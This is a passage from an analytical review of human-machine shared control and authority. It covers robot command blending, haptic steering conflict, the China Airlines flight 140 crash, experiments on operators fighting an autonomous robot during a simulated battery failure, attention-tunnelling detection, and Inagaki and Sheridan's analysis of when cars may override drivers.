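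*SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the weight of the operator's commands according to uncertainty in the robot's perception. The robot is an arm on a suspended platform, and it uses a neural network to locate pipes and valves. The operator's weight is 1 if the network's estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold and 0.5 otherwise. The operator can see the weight on a headset and change it with a foot pedal.

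Fifteen people used the arm to grasp a valve while the researchers made its perception fail. When the system could withdraw its help, all 15 succeeded, taking 78 seconds on average. Without this feature, only 6 succeeded, and the average time was 335 seconds. To avoid breaking the robot, the researchers imitated bad guidance by shaking the robot ten times a second. They also used sensor noise that they had already shown their uncertainty estimate could detect. A network that is wrong and confident is a harder case, because the software's commands would then keep half the weight.

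Other recent systems use simpler signals. *SAPS* (2026) pairs an operator with a large neural network that turns images and instructions into robot commands. It compares full operator takeover, a 50/50 blend, and a blend weighted by how closely the two commands point in the same direction. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes a robot that helps little in open space and more when it is about to hit something or reach its predicted goal. Some participants noticed the robot overriding their commands, and these overrides left 2.7% of runs unfinished.

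In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a person corrects a robot while it works. The person's and robot's commands are blended, and the result moves the robot and becomes training data. An earlier method gave the person full control during corrections. Blending may make corrections smoother, but if the person steers left and the robot steers right, the two commands could average to straight ahead, and the robot could learn to repeat that mistake.

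### Whether a 10% share is authority

Bi-CAST, the system in *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), steers a magnetic robot 4 millimetres long through a model of branching blood vessels. The operator moves two magnets, one with each hand, and a neural network sets the weight for each hand separately. The operator's weight never falls below 0.1, which Wang and colleagues say preserves a minimum level of human supervisory control.

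At that minimum, if the operator steers fully left and the software steers fully right, the combined command is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the magnet moves right at 80% of full speed. The operator can stop the magnet only if the software's command is no more than one ninth of the maximum. The operator has a guaranteed influence, but not authority in the Toulouse group's sense, because the operator cannot take the magnet from the software. This influence allows small corrections and lets the operator notice that the controls still respond, but it would not stop the robot from entering the wrong vessel.

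The operator might get more control by gripping harder. Force sensors on the hand controls feed the neural network, and Wang and colleagues present this as a way to negotiate for authority. The network learned its weights from 5,000 video frames that three researchers had scored by hand. They considered the robot's position, the distance to the next branch, the curve of the path and how much of the view was blocked, but not whether the operator wanted to take over. Grip force did make the network's predictions more accurate, but nothing in this training guarantees that a firm grip will give the operator control. Lee and colleagues' foot pedal comes closer to guaranteeing it.

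As assistance, the system did well. Eight people steered the robot along three routes under four kinds of control:

| Control | Average time | Wall contacts per run |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 22.5 s | 2.24 |
| Constant 50/50 blend | 21.6 s | 1.92 |
| Operator's weight 0.3, then 1 near the target | 19.4 s | 1.65 |
| Bi-CAST | 13.7 s | 0.45 |

The network's training and test videos came from the same three routes, so it may do less well in unfamiliar vessels. More importantly for the question of authority, the operator and the software always had the same destination. The test shows that a variable weight helps when the two agree about where to go, but it did not examine the 10% guarantee, which matters only when they disagree.

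### Pushing on the same wheel or stick

In haptic shared control, the operator and a motor both apply force to the same wheel or stick. The machine responds to the control's position, so any conflict between their forces is resolved before a command reaches the machine.

Suppose a car's software is set to turn the steering wheel 10 degrees to the right, and its motor pulls like a spring, with one newton for each degree the wheel is from that angle. A driver who wants the wheel 10 degrees to the left has to hold it there against 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-kilogram bag. The driver can feel which way the software is steering and how far its angle is from their own. But with a blended joystick, the stick can move freely to the left while the robot goes straight, and the operator has to notice the conflict on the screen.

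The driver's arms also act a little like a spring. If k_h is their stiffness and k_r is the motor's, the wheel comes to rest at

(k_h × driver's angle + k_r × software's angle) / (k_h + k_r)

This is the blending formula again, with a = k_h / (k_h + k_r). If the driver and the robot steer toward opposite sides of an obstacle with equal stiffness, the vehicle will therefore still hit it. But drivers can immediately raise their weight in the blend by tensing their arms, without software having to interpret what they want. This gives them something like pre-emptability as long as the motor is too weak to overpower them, though they have less of it when tired or injured.

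Tests of guiding forces have mostly shown benefits. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on tiny magnetic robots in which force feedback improved performance by over 40% when the operator's view was poor. They also cite a study in which guidance towards the target made positioning 65% more accurate. Lee and colleagues tested their flying arm with and without guiding forces, giving operators force feedback and a headset in both cases. Guidance reduced the average time from 149 to 62 seconds and the workload score from 11.7 to 7.4.

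However, the participants used about 17% more torque with guidance, which Lee and colleagues say may reflect either physical effort or confidence. The drawback is clearer when the guidance is wrong. In the test with failing perception, participants who could not get rid of the guiding forces applied 26% more force on average, and most of them failed.

Fitting the guidance to the person can reduce conflict over a shared control. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) reports that De Jonge and colleagues reduced conflict by adjusting, after each attempt, the path the software supports.

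Bi-CAST also has guiding forces, but weakens them as the software's share of control grows. At the maximum share of 90%, only a tenth of the guiding force is left, although the force that warns of nearby walls remains. This avoids a struggle, but operators then feel the software's guidance least when it has the most control.

### China Airlines flight 140

Two agents can also oppose each other through different parts of a machine. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was about to land at Nagoya, Japan, when a pilot accidentally commanded a go-around, which makes the aircraft climb away instead of landing. Inagaki writes that the pilot knew the autopilot was in go-around mode but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it, and kept trying to land.

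The crew pushed the control column forward to lower the nose, which moved the elevator, the hinged surface at the back of the tail. The autopilot was set to climb, so it treated the push as a disturbance and tilted the larger stabiliser to raise the nose. The aircraft did not descend as the crew wanted, so they pushed harder, and the autopilot compensated further. The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed almost fully tilted. When engine thrust increased, the nose rose too steeply for the elevator to bring it down. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

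The air flowing over the tail, not software, combined these commands, and nobody had chosen how much weight each would get. A program that looked for two users of one resource, like the Toulouse group's authority controller, might have missed the conflict, because the crew were using the elevator and the autopilot was using the stabiliser. To catch it, the program would have needed the aircraft's pitch listed as a shared resource.

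Before the accident, Airbus had offered airlines a modification that made the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode if a pilot pushed hard enough on the column. This aircraft did not have it, and regulators made it compulsory after the crash. More generally, US rules for airliners now require that an autopilot not create a potential hazard when the crew apply force to override it. Designers can meet this requirement by making the autopilot disconnect or by preventing it from trimming against the pilots.

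If a light push on the controls disconnects the autopilot, a pilot could do it by accident and leave nobody flying the aircraft. If it takes a heavy push, the autopilot may move the stabiliser a long way before it disconnects. The crew therefore need a clear signal that it has disconnected and a quick way to reverse the stabiliser movement. The rule also applies only to autopilots, so it did not cover MCAS, which moved the stabiliser against the pilots of the 737 MAX.

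### Taking control back and forth

Letting only one agent control the robot at a time avoids averaging their commands or having them struggle over a stick, but if each can pre-empt the other, they can keep taking control from each other. Panagopoulos and colleagues studied this with a simulated robot that either the operator or the software could drive, but not both at once.

In an older system called EMICS, the software compared the robot's speed with the speed an ideal driver would choose. If the robot was doing much worse, control switched between the operator and the software, on the assumption that whichever had not been driving would do better. But the software couldn't distinguish an operator who slowed down to examine something from one who was driving badly. It would take over, the operator would take the robot back and slow down again, and the software would take over once more.

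The newer system, HierEMICS, adds two kinds of information about the operator. A webcam tracks whether the operator is facing the screen, and another program estimates where the operator is trying to go. If the operator looks away while driving, the software takes over. If the operator is facing the screen and seems to be exploring, the software does not intervene, however slowly the robot is moving. The software uses the old comparison of speeds only when neither condition applies.

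Thirteen people used both systems to search a simulated disaster site. At times they also had to solve puzzles about rotated objects, to imitate the distractions of a real mission. These are the averages per run:

| Measure | EMICS | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Switches made by the software | 11.6 | 5.5 |
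| All switches | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |

With EMICS, control changed hands about every 10 seconds. HierEMICS roughly halved the number of conflicts, and 10 of the 13 participants had no collisions, compared with 5 before. The differences in time and workload were not statistically significant. (The paper gives p = 0.23 for collisions, which would not be significant either, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.023, so this looks like a misprint.)

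Panagopoulos and colleagues attribute the fall in collisions to the fall in conflicts. Collisions were frequent when the two agents competed for control of the robot in tight spaces, and participants blamed the conflicts too. But HierEMICS also took over from people who were looking away, which could have prevented some collisions by itself. The experiment made both changes together, so it cannot separate their effects. The experimenters' counts also relied on judgement, though the participants' own counts were close.

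HierEMICS gave the software better criteria for using its rights but left both agents' rights unchanged, and there was still a conflict about once a minute. Panagopoulos and colleagues also mention designs that do change the rights. In one, by Owan and colleagues, control changes hands only if one agent proposes the change and the other agrees. This ends the repeated switching but, like other joint decisions, can delay an urgent change.

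A designer can also choose adjustable autonomy, in which only the operator can switch between manual and autonomous driving. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, tested this on a simulated robot in a maze, with usable results from 23 people. They disrupted the software with sensor noise in one area and the operators with puzzles in another, so that each could drive better than the other in one of the areas. They report that, in various circumstances, operators did better when they could switch than with manual or autonomous driving alone. In this design, the software cannot take control from the operator, so the two cannot compete for control, but the software also cannot step in when the operator is inattentive.

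## What a conflict does to the operator

Operators can be inattentive because they are tired or busy, but the Toulouse group suspects that a conflict with the machine can itself narrow their attention. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which the plan changes unexpectedly and the operator and the machine start working against each other. The operator puts nearly all their effort into this struggle and misses the alarms that would have explained the change. They then understand the situation less well, so the machine's next action is even more likely to surprise them.

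Attentional tunnelling means fixing attention on one display or task so narrowly that the operator misses alarms. Perseveration means continuing with a goal after it stops making sense. The two often occur together, but an operator can notice every alarm and still persist. Tessier and Dehais cite a report in which French air accident investigators attributed more than 40% of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to tunnelling. Crash investigators usually have to infer what the pilot was attending to, whereas experimenters can record it.

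### The battery experiment

In an experiment at ISAE, a ground robot headed home while its operator was still steering. In the 2012 journal version of the study, Dehais and colleagues tested 13 defence staff with experience operating robots. The participants sat in a closed room and used a joystick and a 24-inch screen to control a real robot outdoors. The top of the screen showed a panoramic video from the robot. Below it were a strip showing the mission stage, a map, a message panel, a mode indicator and the battery and sensor status.

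Participants practised driving the robot for 20 minutes. The researchers told them about four possible problems: a low battery, a loss of communication, a loss of GPS or a failure of the ultrasound sensors. They explained how each problem would look on the screen and had participants deal with each one once. If the battery was low, participants were to let the robot return to base immediately. The researchers then checked that everyone had understood.

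The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove itself to the search area, looked for the target and asked the operator to take over. The target was a metal panel with a short message on each side, and the operator had to bring the camera within 1.5 metres to read and compare the two. During this task, an experimenter triggered a simulated battery failure, and the robot's software began the return to base. The screen showed three signs of this:

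- The battery icon turned orange, and the words "Low battery" appeared below it.
- The mode indicator changed to "Supervised" and flashed twice.
- The mission strip changed from "Search target" to "Back to base".

The joystick still worked, but whenever the operator released it, the robot rolled towards the base. Nine of the 13 participants kept trying to identify the target. They had 50 seconds to notice the failure. They said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them, but that they had not seen the battery warning or the other changes. The other four noticed quickly and let the robot go. An earlier report by Mercier and colleagues, from 2010, lists 14 participants, 10 of whom persisted. Neither report explains the difference.

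An eye tracker and chest electrodes recorded what happened during the failure:

| Average during the battery failure | Persisted (9 people) | Let the robot go (4 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.77 beats per minute | 3.21 beats per minute |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95.43% | 82.10% |
| Areas of the screen looked at | 3.11 | 7.75 |

With only four people in the comparison group, Dehais and colleagues did not test these differences statistically. The table also groups participants by what they did, and those who let the robot go had no more driving to do, so their lower heart rate and wider gaze may partly result from that decision.

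### Whether the conflict narrowed attention

Among the nine who persisted, attention was already narrowing before the battery failed. The share of time they spent on the video rose at every stage of the mission, as expected, since they had to read the target through the camera, and it rose again after the failure. But every mission included a battery failure, so the experiment cannot show how much their attention would have narrowed without one during another 50 seconds of close inspection.

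Dehais and colleagues argue that stress from the conflict is the more likely cause, because the visual task did not get harder when the battery failed. That is plausible, but the task as a whole did get harder, because the robot now drove off whenever the operator released the joystick.

In each of the first three stages, the four who noticed the failure had also spent less time on the video and looked at more of the screen than the others. Their heart rates were lower in the second and third stages. Dehais and colleagues mention an earlier flight study in which people who scanned more displays were better at detecting unusual events. Noticing the battery failure may therefore have depended on habits people brought to the experiment.

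The 2010 report by Mercier and colleagues lists which of the three signs each person looked at. The four who understood had each looked at the battery icon and at least one other sign, and their conflicts with the robot lasted between 6 and 35 seconds. Of the 10 who persisted, three looked at none of the signs. The other seven looked at one or two but either did not take them in or did not connect them with the robot's behaviour, so a brighter icon might not have helped them.

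Commitment may also have contributed. Dehais and colleagues cite psychological theories that people find it harder to drop a goal the longer and more strongly they have pursued it, and the whole mission had led up to identifying the target.

The experiment best supports the last part of the vicious circle. Operators who did not understand why the robot was leaving kept taking back control, which prolonged the conflict. The evidence that the conflict itself narrowed their attention is weaker.

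### Replacing the video with a message

Designers often respond to missed alarms by adding more alarms or making them more conspicuous. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) argue in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* that this is little use if operators cannot turn their attention away from what they are doing. They tested a "cognitive countermeasure", which briefly replaces the display the operator is focusing on with an explanation.

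When the battery failed, the video went blank for one second. For the next three seconds, it was replaced by a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. The video then came back with the message over it for three more seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

| During the battery failure | No message (12 people) | Message (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who persisted | 8 | 1 |
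| Heart rate above resting level | 11.48 beats per minute | 1.55 beats per minute |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 91.13% | 60.05% |
| Areas of the screen looked at | 4.66 | 7.81 |

All 11 people who got the message noticed the failure and understood what the robot was doing. If the message had no effect, random assignment would produce a difference in persistence this large only about once in 100 experiments.

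The paper says that assignment was random, but the group without the message seems to be the 13 people from the first experiment with one left out. Both groups include exactly four people who noticed the failure. Removing one 23-year-old who had looked at three areas from the original 13 would also produce the smaller group's average age and average number of areas looked at. Mercier and colleagues describe the test of the message as a second experiment. The researchers could have assigned everyone before the first session, but none of the reports describes this. If they recruited the groups with and without the message separately, differences between the recruits could explain part of the result. If the group without the message came from the first experiment, its results do not independently confirm that experiment.

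The number of successes also differs between the reports. Mercier and colleagues write that 10 of 12 people gave control back at once, while Tessier and Dehais give 9 of 11. In the 2011 paper, 10 of 11 decided to let the robot go. The participants were probably the same people. The 2011 paper excluded one participant because of problems with the eye tracker, which would turn 10 of 12 into 9 of 11. The 2010 report shows that one of the remaining two released the robot after 26 seconds, and counting that person as a success gives 10 of 11.

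The countermeasure combined the removal of a display, an explanation placed where the operator was already looking, and a pause in the robot's movement. The eye tracker data give some idea of what the blank screen did alone. In the second before the message appeared, 9 of the 11 people looked away from the video, five of them to the battery gauge, three to the mission strip and one to the map. Blanking the video therefore seems to have moved people's eyes, but it may not have been necessary. Testing this would have required another group who saw the same message on top of a working video.

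The message appeared as soon as the battery failed, before the operator and the robot had begun to compete for the steering. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt explanation can prevent most of these conflicts, but it did not test whether the same message would free an operator from tunnelling after half a minute of fighting the robot.

### The two who kept control

The two people who did not release the robot at once had both looked at all three signs. They said the message had made them aware of the conflict, but they wanted to stay near the target because they thought the battery would last long enough. One released it after 26 seconds, and the other kept control for the full 50.

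These two operators had a logical conflict with the robot, while most of the others had a knowledge conflict. The message could correct a lack of knowledge, but repeating it would have given these two no new information.

They had disobeyed their instructions, but the experiment cannot show whether they were wrong about the battery, because the failure was simulated. On a real mission, an operator might reasonably judge that a target was worth the risk of losing a robot, and a system that treated all persistence as tunnelling would misclassify this judgement as a lapse of attention.

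Pilots have behaved similarly. Dehais and colleagues recall an earlier flight-simulator experiment in which 2 of the 13 pilots who received countermeasures continued to land even though they knew it was dangerous. The experiment came from *GHOST*, in which Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron proposed tracking a pilot's actions, detecting conflicts in them and choosing a countermeasure. The pilots' decision is harder to defend than the robot operators', because a real crash would have killed people rather than just destroying a robot. In both experiments, the countermeasure informed people and let them decide.

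### Detecting tunnelling from gaze and heart rate

In the battery experiment, the researchers knew when to send the message because they had caused the failure themselves. On a real mission, software would have to work out when an operator needed the message. Tessier and Dehais describe a first attempt at this, based on the recordings from their experiments.

The software combines five measurements using fuzzy rules, which can treat a value as partly high instead of simply high or low:

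1. It turns three gaze measurements into a score for focus. These are the share of time spent on the video, the number of screen areas the operator looks at in a given period, and how often their gaze moves between areas.
2. It turns the operator's heart rate, and how much this varies, into a score for cardiac stress.
3. It combines both scores into one for tunnelling, which it shows as a green, yellow or red alert.

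Tessier and Dehais give two examples. In both, the alert went from green to red during manual driving. It stayed red for the participant who missed the battery failure. For the participant who noticed the failure, it stayed red until the conflict ended, then returned to green over about ten seconds.

The group considers both results consistent with what the participants did. But the second participant recognised the problem while the alert was red, so the software would have flagged someone who did not need help. The software may be detecting hard concentration, which does not always stop people from noticing a warning. Two examples also cannot establish an error rate, especially when they come from the experiments the group used to develop the method.

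False alarms matter because dangerous tunnelling is probably rare. In an invented example, software checks an operator 1,000 times, and the operator is tunnelling during 10 of those checks. If the software detects 90% of the tunnelling and wrongly flags 10% of the other checks, it will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Blanking the video on every alarm would interrupt the operator needlessly 11 times for each useful interruption. Blanking it only when other software has also detected a conflict in the robot's plan should prevent many of the needless interruptions.

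Dehais and colleagues consider heart rate useful for analysing an experiment afterwards but poorly suited to real-time detection, because emotion affects it, it varies a lot between people, and changes are hard to detect over short periods. They found gaze more reliable, and it also shows which display has captured the operator's attention. *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling* (Regis, Dehais and colleagues, 2012) therefore concentrates on the eyes.

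Even good gaze data can be hard to interpret. *The Attention-Aware Pipeline* (2026) describes a four-piece band that rehearsed wearing eye trackers. The bassist had the narrowest gaze, spent 66.2% of the measured viewing time on the band's leader and blinked 33.2 times a minute, more than double the usual resting rate. The paper treats this pattern as consistent with tunnelling, but a bassist may be right to watch the leader, and these measurements do not show that the bassist missed anything. The researchers also had to ignore the drummer's blink rate because drumming raises it. A robot operator's measurements could be misleading for similar reasons.

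### Estimating what the operator understands

Another approach is to estimate situation awareness directly. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, gave 31 people 24 minutes of simulated flying tasks. They paused the simulation 12 times, blanked the displays and asked 18 yes-or-no questions about what was happening. Six sensors recorded the participants' eye movements, heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, brain electrical activity and brain blood oxygen.

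The researchers then built models to predict the scores from the sensor data. They report accuracy as Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions on new data and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score.

| What the questions tested | Q² |
|---|---|
| Perceiving what is there | 0.14 |
| Understanding what it means | 0.00 |
| Foreseeing what will happen | 0.26 |
| All three together | 0.36 |

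A Q² of 0.36 means that the typical error is about 20% smaller than the error from guessing the average. That could help researchers compare displays, but it is a weak basis for deciding that a particular operator has lost track of the situation. The models did worst at predicting understanding, which seems to be what failed when people in the battery experiment looked at a sign without grasping what it meant. But the questions covered many details of the simulation, so a detector for one specific misunderstanding might do better.

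Li, Li and Lyu study a narrower problem, controllers' failures to detect warnings in airport towers that use digital displays. They sort these failures into types based on situation awareness and look for signs of each type in the controllers' gaze. This could be more useful than a single score for tunnelling, because a controller who never looked at a warning needs different help from one who looked but did not understand it.

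### Later tests of attention cues

Later studies have tried gentler ways of redirecting attention. In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) tested a flash that tinted the whole screen orange-red for 0.3 seconds, at 15% opacity so that the information underneath stayed visible. The 22 air traffic controllers in the study did not know about the flash beforehand, but it shortened their reaction times and helped them detect more events. The half who worked out what it was for still missed 8.3% of the events.

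In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) used gaze to decide when operators needed a cue. Their 25 participants, mostly students with military training, protected a simulated convoy with the help of three drones. Only if a participant had not looked at an important change within three seconds, the system cued them by displaying a message, changing a colour or making part of the screen blink. Each participant did one mission with the cues and one without.

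Scores were higher with the cues overall, but the improvement appeared only among people who first did the mission without them. Those who had the cues first scored about the same both times. This pattern would appear if cues and practice helped by similar amounts, because the two benefits would add up for people who had the cues second and cancel out for those who had them first. Jei and colleagues also suggest that people may need some experience before they can use the cues well, and their experiment cannot rule this out.

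The cues did not clearly shorten the time people took to decide after an interruption. The eye tracker also could not be calibrated properly for two of the 25 participants during the mission with cues. A system that depends on gaze needs a fallback for such people, and it has to detect bad data so that it does not treat them as a sign that the operator is not looking.

Neither study repeated the battery experiment. Both support the general idea that a well-timed cue can help people notice things, but neither tested whether a conflict with a machine causes tunnelling or whether removing a display works better than adding to it.

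### Removing information

A blank screen can hide something the operator needs to see. If the robot had been moving towards a person when the video disappeared, the countermeasure could have caused an accident. The researchers avoided this risk by stopping the robot, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and stopping a car suddenly can be dangerous.

Dehais and colleagues recognise the problem. They would use countermeasures only when ordinary alerts have failed and safety is at risk, for instance from a collision, and only after a reliable analysis of the situation. They see less danger in blanking a pilot's head-up display, because the same information is available elsewhere in the cockpit.

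These restrictions are sensible, but their experiment did not follow the first one, because the message appeared at the same moment as the ordinary alerts. It would be safer to show the explanation over the working video first and remove the video only if the operator did not respond. The tinted flash in *Red Alert* suggests designers can sometimes attract attention without hiding anything.

### Monitoring operators

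Smith and colleagues accept that their full set of sensors may be too obtrusive for real work, and found that a smaller set could keep the predictions as accurate. An eye tracker mounted near the screen, like the one Jei and colleagues used, is easier to tolerate because the operator does not have to wear anything.

A system that estimates stress and attention also produces a record of them, which an employer could use to judge staff or to blame an operator after an accident. Unlike volunteers in an experiment, employees may not feel free to refuse. Deleting the data after each mission would reduce the risk of misuse, but investigators might then lose evidence that could clear the operator. One compromise would be to keep the data for a limited time and allow access only for investigating accidents.

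The case for monitoring also depends on how well it works. Operators might reasonably accept an eye tracker that often prevented accidents. Collecting brain and heart data is harder to justify if the resulting prediction is only slightly better than a guess, particularly if the system could use that prediction to take control away from the operator.

### Influencing operators without their notice

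In the study by Jei and colleagues, 88% of participants said they had not noticed the cues. The researchers present this as an advantage because conspicuous alerts can annoy people. Tessier and Dehais likewise call for research on ways to influence operators without disturbing them, including "subliminal" guidance.

When software can steer operators' decisions without their knowledge, they keep their formal authority, because they can still take any resource they could take before, but that authority is worth less to them. Operators can ignore a cue they think is wrong only if they know about it. Otherwise, they cannot correct for its mistakes, and it would be unfair to hold them fully responsible for a decision it influenced.

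A cue that depends on where operators happen to be looking is much harder for them to learn than a fixed layout. Every interface arguably influences people in ways they do not notice, and nobody thinks designers take authority from the operator by choosing which display is largest and which warnings are red. But a fixed layout is the same every day, so operators can learn its effects and complain about them.

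Telling operators about the cues in advance would meet much of this objection and need not make the cues less effective. The flash in Saint-Lot and colleagues' experiment most helped the controllers who understood it, although they may have been more alert than the others. The message in the battery experiment was also open about what had happened and what the robot was doing, and the two operators who disagreed could keep steering.

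## Deciding who should hold authority

In the battery experiment, the robot had no right to stop its operator from steering. This fits the common principle that a machine may advise, assist and even act alone for a while, but the human must have final authority over it.

### The case for the human

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, gives the usual argument for the principle that the human must be in command, which is that the human bears the ultimate responsibility for safety. Some laws support the same principle. The Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 international treaty, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances", and Inagaki considers a car that brakes or steers on its own not fully compatible with this requirement.

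Machines also respond wrongly to some situations, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. A person with final authority can correct mistakes that the designers did not foresee, if the person notices them in time.

Regulators also worry that drivers will stop watching the road if the car always steps in. In Japan, carmakers, academics and the government have worked together since 1991 on the Advanced Safety Vehicle project. Its guidelines say that an assistance system should follow the driver's intent, avoid causing overtrust and let the driver override it. When Inagaki wrote, Japanese cars could already tighten the seat belt, sound a warning and then brake by themselves if the driver reacted too late. But manufacturers set this system up to reduce collision damage rather than avoid collisions, partly because of the regulators' worry.

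Inagaki doubts that automatic emergency braking would make drivers careless. Drivers can come to trust adaptive cruise control too much because they use it every day, and relying on it lets them relax or look for a turning. Emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, and most drivers never see it work. Relying on it during those seconds would gain a driver nothing and risk their life.

This argument covers only the emergency. A driver who believes that the car will brake can read messages or follow too closely on every journey, and benefits from doing so long before any emergency. Data are needed to show whether drivers really behave like this, and Inagaki offers a framework for thinking about the question but no measurements.

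### Inagaki and Sheridan's challenge

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context. It challenges the argument that humans should have final authority because they are responsible for the outcome. If an emergency leaves too little time for anyone to react, giving the driver all the authority does not make it reasonable to blame the driver for the crash.

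They analyse two situations. In one, the driver omits a necessary action: the car ahead slows sharply, and a distracted driver does not brake. In the other, the driver starts a dangerous action, such as changing lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The car's computer could respond to the omission with a warning or by braking automatically. For the lane change, Inagaki and Sheridan compare three responses:

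| Response | What the car does | Can the driver still change lanes? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the driver to stop the manoeuvre | Yes |
| Soft protection | Makes the steering wheel stiffer | Yes, by pushing harder |
| Hard protection | Ignores the driver's steering for a while | No |

In the Toulouse group's terms, hard protection gives the software a control guarantee over the steering, so the driver cannot take it back while the protection lasts. Soft protection lets the software intervene without asking, but the driver can take the steering back.

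### Braking for a distracted driver

In the braking case, the computer first determines whether the traffic situation is unsafe and, if so, checks whether the driver is already braking. Either judgement can be wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan write U for an unsafe situation, S for a safe one and NA for a driver who is taking no action. The same letters in quotation marks stand for the computer's conclusions. P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies an unsafe situation as unsafe, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it classifies a safe one as unsafe.

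Suppose the situation is unsafe and the driver is not braking. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer gets both judgements right and the driver then responds. If the computer's two kinds of error are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(warning prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver responds)

Automatic braking does not need the driver, so the last factor drops out:

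P(braking prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

With invented values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.7, a warning prevents the accident with probability 0.65 and automatic braking with probability 0.93. Braking can never do worse on this measure, because its formula omits a factor that cannot be greater than 1. However, the formula assumes that the brakes work and that the computer applies them early enough.

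Including safe situations changes the comparison. Suppose drivers are not braking on 10,000 occasions, 10 of them dangerous and 9,990 safe, and the computer wrongly detects danger in 2% of the safe ones.

| | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented, out of 10 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Needless interventions, out of 9,990 | 196 warnings | 196 brakings |

Automatic braking prevents about 2.8 more accidents than a warning alone, but it also brakes the car 196 times for no reason, when a warning system would only have sounded a false alarm. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that needless braking is a more serious nuisance than a false alarm, because a car that brakes suddenly on a clear road may be hit from behind.

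What decides between the two is how bad an accident is compared with a needless braking. Automatic braking is the better choice if

10 × 0.95 × 0.3 × (cost of an accident) > 9,990 × 0.02 × (extra cost of a needless braking)

where 0.3 is the chance that a driver does not respond to a warning, and the extra cost is how much worse a needless braking is than a needless warning. The factor P("NA"|NA) appears on both sides and cancels. With these numbers, automatic braking is worthwhile if an accident is more than about 70 times as bad as a needless braking. That seems likely if the accident would be a serious crash and the braking only startles people. But if more than one needless braking in 70 caused an equally serious crash, warnings would be safer.

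The threshold depends heavily on how rare danger is. If only one of the 10,000 occasions were dangerous, an accident would have to be about 700 times as bad. A machine can therefore be excellent at recognising emergencies and still be a poor choice to hold authority, because it makes so many more judgements in safe conditions than in dangerous ones.

Designers can reduce needless braking by letting the computer wait. Automatic brakes act at once, so the computer can keep collecting evidence until late in the emergency, whereas a warning must leave the driver time to react. If waiting reduced the rate of false judgements from 2% to 0.2%, there would be about 20 needless brakings instead of 196, and an accident would need to be only 7 times as bad as a needless braking to justify automatic braking. Warnings and automatic action also work well together. In Inagaki's layered design, the car warns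 the driver first and acts only if the driver does not correct the problem or little time is left.

The calculation probably makes warnings look more effective than they are, because it keeps the driver's response rate fixed at 70%. In the example, only about one warning in 22 is genuine, and drivers who learn this may start to ignore them all. Inagaki and Sheridan mention the risk of distrust but do not include it in their formulas.

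### Blocking a lane change

In a lane change, the computer makes its judgements in the opposite order. It first detects that the driver is about to change lanes, perhaps from frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear. Detecting an intention is harder than detecting a foot on the brake, so this adds a source of error. But if the car silently stiffens the wheel when the driver doesn't intend to turn it, the driver will probably never notice.

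When the lane change is dangerous, hard protection prevents the accident if the computer gets both judgements right. Soft protection also requires the driver to yield to the resistance, and a warning requires the driver to heed it, so hard protection prevents the most accidents. When the lane change is safe and the computer wrongly intervenes, a warning annoys the driver, soft protection makes the driver push harder, and hard protection prevents the lane change.

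The choice between soft and hard protection depends on how many drivers push back and how often they are right. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 lane changes are dangerous, and that the computer detects 90% of the drivers' intentions and 95% of the dangers but falsely detects danger in 2% of the safe cases. It will resist about 9 dangerous lane changes and 18 safe ones. Suppose also that drivers push through the resistance in 20% of the dangerous cases, because they still have not seen the other car, and in 80% of the safe ones. Hard protection would then prevent about 2 more accidents than soft protection and block about 14 more safe lane changes. Most of those 14 drivers would only lose some time, but one might be steering around a child, and hard protection would then cause an accident.

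Inagaki and Sheridan also report driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, in which the computer never made a mistake. Warnings prevented fewer accidents than automatic action by the car, because some drivers ignored them. Drivers accepted automatic braking well, but did not fully accept hard protection that blocked lane changes, even though it worked better than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do. Drivers on real roads would have more reason to be reluctant, because real computers make mistakes.

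The 2012 analysis makes a good case that a machine should sometimes be able to start acting without the human's consent, but a weaker case that the human should be unable to stop it. Inagaki and Sheridan themselves recommend letting drivers take authority back, as soft protection does. Much of the principle of final human authority therefore still holds, except in emergencies when a person has no time to use an override well or is in no condition to use one.

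### Passing a decision on after a time limit

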